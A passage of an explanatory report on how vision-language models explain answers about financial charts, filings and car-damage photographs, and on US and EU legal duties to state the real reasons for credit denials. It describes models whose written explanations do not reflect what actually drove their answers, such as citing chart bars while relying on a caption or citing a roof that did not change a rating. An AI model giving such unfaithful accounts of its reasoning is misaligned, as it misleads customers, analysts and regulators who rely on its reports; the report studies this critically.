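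Even a successful review protects only the patient whose case is reviewed. The doctor who confirms the nodule's size and the guideline may never learn that the model recommends no scan for a similar patient from another hospital.

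## Financial charts, documents and claims photographs

Explanations in finance are often easier to check than those in medicine, because charts and filings contain numbers that a reader can look up or recalculate. Analysts can ask vision-language models about charts in research reports, tables in company filings, and receipts. Insurers can use the same models on photographs of damaged cars, but checking those explanations is closer to checking one about an X-ray. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (Hatzesberger and Nonneman, 2025) also mentions roof damage and fraudulent invoices.

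Several research groups test their systems on FinMME, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues. It has 11,099 questions about 4,458 images taken from research reports and web pages. Some questions have one right option, some have several, and some require a calculation. In 2025, GPT-4o averaged 46.6% on the benchmark.

### One chart question, stage by stage

In *AgentFinVQA*, Narayanan and Raza (2026) built a system that divides a chart question among several model calls. One of their examples from FinMME is a stacked bar chart of ticket sizes, which are the amounts of individual transactions. The task is to find the financial years in which the segment from 10,000 to 25,000 exceeded 40%. A model that answered in a single call listed FY18 to FY22, but the right answer was FY18 to FY20.

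AgentFinVQA handles such a question in five stages:

1. A planner reads the question and the options but doesn't see the chart. It lists what to look for and, if several options may be right, gives instructions to check each one separately.
2. A text reader transcribes the axis labels, the legend and any printed values.
3. A legend reader records which colour stands for which ticket size.
4. A vision model receives the chart, the plan and the transcribed text, and writes a draft answer with an explanation. In the example, the system rejected FY23 because its value was 39.6%.
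5. A verifier, which is another model call, compares the draft with the chart and either confirms or revises it.

For some bar and pie charts, a program also counts the pixels of each colour before the vision stage. The program runs only if the question contains a word such as "largest", so it probably didn't run here. The system stores every stage's inputs, outputs and times in one file.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the main model, AgentFinVQA scored 71.24% on FinMME, compared with 63.56% for a single call to the same model. These scores include partial credit, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 56.4% to 65.1%. Some of the gain probably came from better handling of the answer format. In development tests, adding separate instructions for questions with several correct options raised accuracy on those questions from 30.2% to 53.5%.

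Many financial institutions can't send client documents to an outside company, so Narayanan and Raza also tested Qwen3.6-27B, which an institution can run on its own hardware. Its score rose from 61.68% to 66.52%, with no reliable gain on questions without answer options. In all these tests, the models also received the analyst's caption and related sentences where available, so a correct answer didn't always have to come from the chart.

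### Most errors are among the confirmed answers

Answers that the verifier confirmed were exactly right 68.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those it revised. Narayanan and Raza suggest that analysts review the revised answers first. However, the verifier confirmed about 81% of answers, so the errors as a share of all answers are

$$0.81\times(1-0.682)\approx 0.258\ \text{(confirmed)},\qquad 0.19\times(1-0.556)\approx 0.084\ \text{(revised)}.$$

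The confirmed answers therefore contain

$$\frac{0.258}{0.258+0.084}\approx 75\%$$

of all the errors. Analysts who reviewed only the revised answers would read 19% of the output and could find at most a quarter of the errors. Reading a random 19% would find about 19% of them, so the verdict is only slightly better than chance as a way to choose what to review.

If the verifier proposes changing a draft answer but reports a confidence below 0.75, the system keeps the draft and still labels it "confirmed". The verifier was also least likely to revise answers that resulted from misunderstanding the question, confusing the legend or misreading a value, and these errors made up nearly two-thirds of the failures with Gemini.

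The stored file is still useful. If the text reader had transcribed 39.6% as 43.6%, an analyst could find the mistake and see which later stages received it. Narayanan and Raza found a bug in their own software by reading these files. But an audit trail records only the input and output of each model call, not how the model got from one to the other. The vision model could take its answer from the analyst's caption and then write an explanation about the bars.

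One of the system's rules could even encourage such explanations. If the explanation doesn't name at least one legend label, the system runs the vision stage again, which happened in 13.2% of cases. This ensures that the explanation mentions the legend, but not that the answer depends on it. Because the stages exchange text, researchers could easily test for dependence by changing one transcribed value and checking whether the answer changes, much as others have done with the written reasoning of medical models.

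### Explanations in words and in boxes

*ChartQA-X* (Hegde, Fazli and Seifi, 2025) provides 28,299 written explanations for questions about charts. In one example, the question is whether the two smallest bars add up to more than the largest. The explanation gives the two smallest values, 9.17 for Chad and 9.29 for Venezuela, and compares their sum, 18.46, with 15.01 for Trinidad and Tobago. A reader can check all of this in seconds if the values are printed on the chart.

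Six models wrote the explanations in ChartQA-X. As in *VinDr-CXR-VQA*, the models were given the correct answer, so the explanations don't show how a model found it. The models also had the chart's data table, and an automatic score selected one explanation for each question. Two parts of that score have "faithfulness" in their names, but they measure how closely the explanation matches the wording of the instructions and question.

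A model can also draw boxes around the bars, points or labels that support its answer. Boxes around Chad, Venezuela and Trinidad and Tobago would immediately show whether the model had selected the right bars, but not whether it had added their values correctly. A written explanation shows the calculation but may leave the reader to search for the bars, so the two formats work best together. Neither format shows what the answer depended on. On chest X-rays, the boxes that models drew around their evidence overlapped little with the regions that experiments had shown to affect their answers.

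In *FIND*, Das, Vishal and colleagues (2026) found cases in finance, too, in which a model's reasoning did not match the option it chose. They tested models on FinVQA, a benchmark of 18,900 finance questions in English and five Indian languages, about a fifth of them with images. Their remedy, also called FIND, trains the model further on correct answers and restricts its output to valid options.

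The restriction guarantees a readable answer but removes the text in which a reader could notice a contradiction. Das and colleagues warn that it may hide reasoning errors and create an illusion of reliability. On English questions with images, the restriction alone lowered accuracy for seven of nine models, for example from 68.3% to 62.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B. This may be because the models could no longer write out their calculations. If so, finance differs from medicine, where reasoning before answering has usually made answers about images less accurate. In Bengali, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 65.2% with the restriction, perhaps because its unrestricted answers were often badly formatted.

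### Checking claims against a company's documents

A financial answer often combines facts from a chart with an interpretation of them. *EvidenceLens* (Gu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that splits an answer into separate claims and shows them in a grid beside passages, table cells and chart regions from the company's documents. Each grid cell shows whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim.

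In one example, the question is whether a company's profit margin improved mainly because of greater efficiency rather than one-off items, and a chatbot confidently answers "yes". EvidenceLens finds a table row and a chart that support the claim that the margin rose. Management's discussion and a table of costs partly support the claim about efficiency. But the claim that one-off items were unimportant conflicts with a footnote about an asset sale, a jump in other operating income and a spike in the third quarter. An analyst could therefore keep the claim about the higher margin and correct the rest.

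The prototype ranks claims for review by the formula

$$r=0.5\max(0,\ \text{confidence}-\text{support})+0.3\,k+0.1\,u+0.1\,w.$$

Here $k$ is 1 if any evidence contradicts the claim, $u$ is 1 if all the evidence is of one kind, such as text, and $w$ is 1 if the claim is a weakly supported explanation. Otherwise, each is 0. For example, a claim with a confidence of 0.9 and support of 0.6 gets a priority of 0.15, or 0.45 if any evidence contradicts it. The designers chose these weights themselves and illustrated the prototype with two cases, so it's unclear whether the prototype would help analysts find more errors.

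EvidenceLens looks for evidence after a model has written the answer. It can therefore show that the documents support a claim, but not that the model relied on them.

An extracted figure can mislead even if it exactly matches one in the document, because it may be the wrong figure. Hatzesberger and Nonneman had five language models extract figures from the text of three insurers' annual reports. All five always extracted solvency ratios and discount rates correctly, but two smaller models got the financial strength ratings right in only 66.7% and 71.7% of runs. The most common mistake was to give a credit rating for the company or its debt instead of the rating of its strength as an insurer. A reader who checked the report would find that credit rating there and might not notice that it was the wrong kind of rating.

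### Misleading charts

A chart can mislead a model even when its data are correct. In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) made 800 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in an ordinary and a misleading version. The misleading versions used eight design tricks, including turning the vertical axis upside down, starting it above zero, stretching the chart, and drawing pie charts in perspective. Ten models answered a multiple-choice question about each chart on a seven-point scale, such as "strong decrease" to "strong increase", and justified their choice. The prompts gave no hint that a chart might be misleading.

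Upside-down axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Stretching or compressing the charts did so for nine models, and shortening the axes did so for seven. Explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust commercial model, mentioned the upside-down axis in 79 of 100 cases. The open models' explanations never mentioned it, so a reader who saw only one of these explanations would have had no warning that the trend ran the other way.

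A changed answer isn't always a worse one, since a model may have been wrong about the ordinary chart too. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore measured how much further each answer moved from the truth. If $G_i$ is the correct option for pair $i$, $O_i$ the model's answer for the ordinary chart and $M_i$ its answer for the misleading one, then

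$$\text{Deception Score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(|M_i-G_i|-|O_i-G_i|\bigr).$$

For example, if the correct option is 3 and the model's answer moves from 4 to 6, that pair contributes 2. The researchers also tested a remedy in which the model first writes down the chart's values and axis settings, then answers from both the chart and this description. The table shows the scores for six of the ten models.

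| Model | All tricks, direct answer | Upside-down axis, direct answer | All tricks, description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 1.97 | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 2.19 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.18 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.39 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 2.11 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 2.57 | 0.275 |

Writing the description first lowered the score for eight of the ten models. The description format included an optional field for visual warnings, which may have prompted models to look for tricks even though the instructions didn't mention any. A low score can also be a bad sign, as with Qwen3-VL-2B, which scored exactly 0 on shortened axes, apparently because it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. All the models in the two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

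Mahbub and colleagues also compared the two Gemini models' descriptions and answers for 50 misleading charts. In one case, both models described the axis as upside down, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro used this to answer correctly that the trend was rising. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as if the axis were normal. An analyst who read only its description might have assumed that its answer accounted for the inverted axis.

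### Whether predictions depend on the chart evidence

There is much less direct evidence on faithfulness in finance than in medicine, where researchers have swapped X-rays, erased lesions and rewritten models' reasoning. The closest equivalent for charts is the benchmark in Wang's *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which uses candlestick charts. Each mark on these charts shows the opening, highest, lowest and closing price for one period. Technical analysts look for patterns in the marks, such as a breakout, in which the price leaves the range it has been trading in. They find a breakout more convincing when trading is heavy, as they do a moving-average crossover.

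Breakouts usually come at the end of a trend. A model that only continues the recent trend will therefore give much the same answers as one that recognizes breakouts. Wang proves that ordinary testing may be unable to tell them apart. If the trend and the pattern go together in all but a share $\varepsilon$ of charts, then there are cases in which a test on $m$ charts has a worst-case error rate of at least

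$$\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-m\varepsilon).$$

If the two differ in one chart in 1,000 and the test uses 100 charts, the error rate is at least 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Wang's solution is to change the pattern and keep the trend. For instance, one edit turns a breakout into a failed one by lowering the last closing price and the last volume bar, with all the older prices unchanged. A model that uses the pattern should then report a lower probability that the price will rise. To separate the two influences, Wang fits the equation

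$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta_S S+\beta_E E+\gamma_q+\gamma_s+\text{noise},$$

where $p$ is the model's stated probability of a rise, $S$ the past trend and $E$ the direction of the added pattern. The two $\gamma$ terms allow for the wording of the prompt and the style of the chart.

The trend had a large positive effect on every model's answers, while the pattern had either no effect or one opposite to what technical analysts' rules imply. Open models' answers mostly didn't depend on the pattern. When commercial models' answers did, they often moved in the opposite direction to the rules, so those models may have interpreted the pattern differently rather than overlooked it.

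Wang also uses charts whose future has no connection with their past, so the best estimate of the probability of a rise is always 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's estimates were off by an average of 22 percentage points. Its average estimate differed by 32 points between the charts with the strongest upward trends and those with the strongest downward trends.

The matched pairs test whether a model uses evidence that an analyst would cite. A separate measure in the benchmark comes closer to testing faithfulness. It edits the region the model itself cited and compares the effect on the probability with the effect of an equally large edit elsewhere. Wang asked for short explanations without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

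*Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with real prices. The researchers showed models a daily and a weekly chart of the same stock and asked them to predict its return over the next 30 trading days. Most models did well only when a rising or falling trend persisted, but 68% of the days in the data belonged to markets without a clear direction. This is weaker evidence than Wang's, because a model could read a chart perfectly and still fail to predict the price.

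### Photographs of damaged cars

Photographs of damage rarely contain numbers that a reader can recalculate. Hatzesberger and Nonneman fine-tuned GPT-4o on photographs of cars with six types of damage, such as dents and scratches. On 300 new photographs, it named the right type 88.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% before fine-tuning and 83.7% for a conventional image classifier. The fine-tuned model could also describe where the damage was, which the classifier couldn't. The dataset didn't record the correct locations, so someone had to check these descriptions by eye.

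Hatzesberger and Nonneman also warn that image generators can add realistic damage to a photograph of an undamaged car. A model could describe the fake dent correctly and base its answer on it, so the explanation would be correct and faithful even though the claim was fraudulent. Insurers therefore have to check separately whether a photograph is genuine.

*Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (Hogale, Pai and Ravi, 2026) describes a system that writes damage reports and claim letters. Its small language model, a version of Qwen-VL, identified the type of damage correctly 87.3% of the time but could not reliably locate it. The model reported damage in reflections and missed long scratches. The system therefore uses a separate image model to mark the damaged area before the language model writes anything.

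Hogale and colleagues tested this design by comparing reports written from three kinds of input, with 100 reports for each. They counted a report as wrong if it mentioned damage of a type or in a place that human annotators had not marked. The share of wrong reports was 92% with only the claimant's description of the incident, 78% with only the photograph, and 31% with the photograph, the marked area and a summary of the damage.

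That comparison probably overstates how well the system would work in practice. The researchers took the marked areas in the test from the same human annotations they used for scoring, so the model had in effect received the correct locations. It still mentioned unsupported damage in almost a third of its reports. In practice, the image model would supply the marks. For small damage, the overlap between its marks and the true area was more than half of the total area they covered in only 4% of cases. The test also used a 9-billion-parameter language model, while the system uses one with 2 billion. A report based only on the claimant's words could also hardly be expected to locate the damage correctly.

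Hogale and colleagues measured whether the reports were correct, but not whether they reflected how the system reached its conclusions. The stages that assess insurance coverage and propose next steps receive only text, so they can't detect a scratch that the image model missed in the photograph. The customer may then receive a consistent, well-written assessment that omits the scratch.

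## The legal duty to give reasons in credit and insurance

A lender or insurer that uses systems like these may have to tell customers why it turned them down. For credit in the United States, the law requires the stated reasons to be the ones that counted in the decision, so a lender can break the law by giving an explanation that is true and convincing but unfaithful to how the decision was made. This requirement is probably stricter than the FDA's condition for exempting clinical software.

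The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and from Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty has two aims, and inaccurate reasons defeat both. The first is to let people learn why they were refused, for example because they had changed jobs too recently, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The second, which Shanklin and colleagues point to, is to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves.

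### What a notice must contain

The regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires specific reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failing credit score. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, when a scoring system leads to a denial, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

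Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders may use a sample form with a checklist, but under Appendix C of the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking the closest reason is not enough if it isn't the factor they used.

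Regulation B requires an explanation to be faithful about which factors affected the decision, but not to describe the steps between those factors and the result.

### Which rules and guidance remain in force

The CFPB has issued two circulars on complex algorithms. *Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use a "black-box" model whose reasons are hard to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covers the use of the sample forms by lenders that rely on AI.

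Neither is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, while it reviewed whether to keep them (Federal Register, 2025). *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. The description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have mistaken the old document for a new one. Lenders shouldn't rely on the column without the CFPB's own text.

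The withdrawals didn't change the duty. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the circulars only explained how the CFPB read the law, and that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation are unchanged. The CFPB adopted the official interpretation after public notice and comment and can't easily withdraw it. Courts can still find a withdrawn circular's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

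According to Shanklin and colleagues, a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) reports that two organizations sued in October over the CFPB's weakening of the regulation.

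States can add their own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. A list of data is easier to verify than an explanation, but it doesn't show the customer which items affected the decision.

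### Choosing the principal reasons

When a model combines many factors, someone has to decide which were the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

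The result depends on the choice of reference applicant. Suppose a lender rejects someone with four years of credit history, although it often approves people with four years. Comparing this person with an ideal applicant who has 20 years may make the short history look like the main problem, even though it didn't cause the rejection. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference applicant who only just qualifies. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation makes a similar comparison, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so lenders don't have to follow this advice.

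Factors that matter only in combination are harder to deal with. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a higher score means a greater risk of default. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. The bank's method uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Of the two that act together, whichever comes first adds nothing and the other adds 4, so each gets

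$$\tfrac12(0+4)=2.$$

| Factor | Share of the score difference | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name the late payment and the inquiries. But if the applicant had to lower the score by 3.5 points to qualify, correcting either one alone would not be enough, while reducing credit use would be. The notice would also give the applicant no reason to check the lender's figure for credit use, even if it was wrong.

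Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting one, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat such combinations. Until regulators settle this, two lenders with the same model could give the same applicant different reasons, and each could plausibly argue that its reasons were faithful to the model.

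### A hypothetical denial based on a photograph

The official interpretation covers scoring systems and human reviewers but does not mention images. A hypothetical case shows what this leaves unclear. A homeowner applies for a loan secured on the house. A vision-language model rates the property's condition from a photograph, and a scoring system automatically denies the loan because the rating is low. The model's explanation cites missing roof tiles, so the lender gives "condition of roof" as the reason. The tiles are missing, but restoring them in an edited photograph does not change the rating, while editing out a boarded-up house next door raises it enough for approval.

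The applicant would probably pay for a new roof, apply again and get the same answer. The applicant also couldn't object to the use of the neighbouring house without knowing that it had affected the decision.

The notice names the missing tiles, which made no difference, and omits the actual reason. The lender would still think it was accurate, because any employee could see the missing tiles in the photograph. The lender would also go on using a model that marks houses down because of their neighbours.

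The state of neighbouring houses can stand in for the race or income of the people who live there. The Federal Reserve gave a similar warning about rent and employment records in November, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A regulator who read the notice would see an ordinary reason and might look no further. More notices would not reveal the problem, so the regulator would need results from edited photographs.

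The lender might argue that its system scored only one factor, "property condition", and that it doesn't have to explain how the model arrived at the rating. A notice listing only that factor might be accurate but would tell the applicant very little. The interpretation doesn't settle whether a rating taken from a photograph is a single factor or whether each feature that influenced it is also a factor.

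The answer also depends on who makes the decision. If an underwriter read the model's explanation and refused the loan because of the roof, the roof would be the actual reason, since the CFPB requires the reasons for a human decision to reflect what the person reviewed. The notice would then be accurate even though the explanation is unfaithful to the model.

If the lender bought the photograph from another company, it might also have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a lender must give notice when it denies credit based on third-party information about a consumer's creditworthiness or personal characteristics. It is less clear whether a picture of a house counts as such information. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit, so an insurer that refused to cover the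 house would mainly have to follow state insurance law.

### Correct reasons that don't help

The homeowner wasted money because the stated reason was wrong, but a correct reason can have the same result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model cited only the assets as the reason for the refusal. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

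Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and $C$ the facts cited in the explanation that the applicant could change. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision exactly when

$$C\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i.$$

In the example, $C$ contains only the assets, so it misses the set that contains the home.

Arunkumar tested 20 language models on simplified versions of seven rule systems, four for access to computer systems and three for US public benefits. In six of the seven rule systems, citing one reason was almost never enough when several applied. Leading commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell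 to 84%.

Checking whether the explanations were correct didn't reveal these failures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, whether an explanation cited a true reason scored 0.49 as a predictor of whether it would help. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of correctness scored 0.62, while its ratings of whether acting on the explanation would work scored 0.97. A lender that audits its notices only for accuracy could therefore miss these failures.

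Asking the models for every rule that caused the refusal was the most effective simple remedy. It raised the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. Asking three small models to tell people exactly what to change made almost no difference, and following their advice as written would have reversed only 17% to 21% of the refusals.

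The study did not cover credit decisions, insurance or images. Credit scores usually add up many factors, so fixing one problem may be enough for approval more often than in systems where any single rule can refuse a request. But some lenders also deny applications automatically on certain grounds, such as bankruptcy. If five such grounds applied and the notice listed only four, an applicant who fixed those four would still be denied. Regulation B requires lenders to give the reasons for a past decision, not instructions for the next application, so even a fully compliant notice may not help the applicant get a loan.

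### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization's decision significantly affects them and is based on certain high-risk AI systems. The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't include car or home insurance, so a customer whose insurer rejects a claim because of a photograph of a damaged car would generally have to rely on other laws to get an explanation.

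The Act is binding law, but its timetable has been unsettled. The version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date these provisions would begin to apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The right to an explanation applies only to systems on the high-risk list, so delaying the classification rules could also affect that right.

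Article 86 doesn't mention faithfulness or images. If a "main element" of the decision means something that changed the outcome, an explanation that cited the roof in the hypothetical case would misstate one. If it means the grounds the lender formally recorded, the explanation might pass.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

US bank supervisors also expect banks to control the risks of their models, through guidance rather than binding rules. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to check that a model's design is sound, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and have people independent of its developers challenge it. They wrote the guidance for models that produce quantitative estimates, years before vision-language models could explain a photograph. Supervisors can revise or replace such guidance without changing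 what Regulation B requires in a notice.

Ordinary validation might not catch the fault in the hypothetical case. A boarded-up house next door may well predict a lower resale price, so the model's ratings could look accurate against later sales. The bank would find out the explanation was wrong only if its validators also edited the photographs and checked whether the rating changed with the feature it cited.
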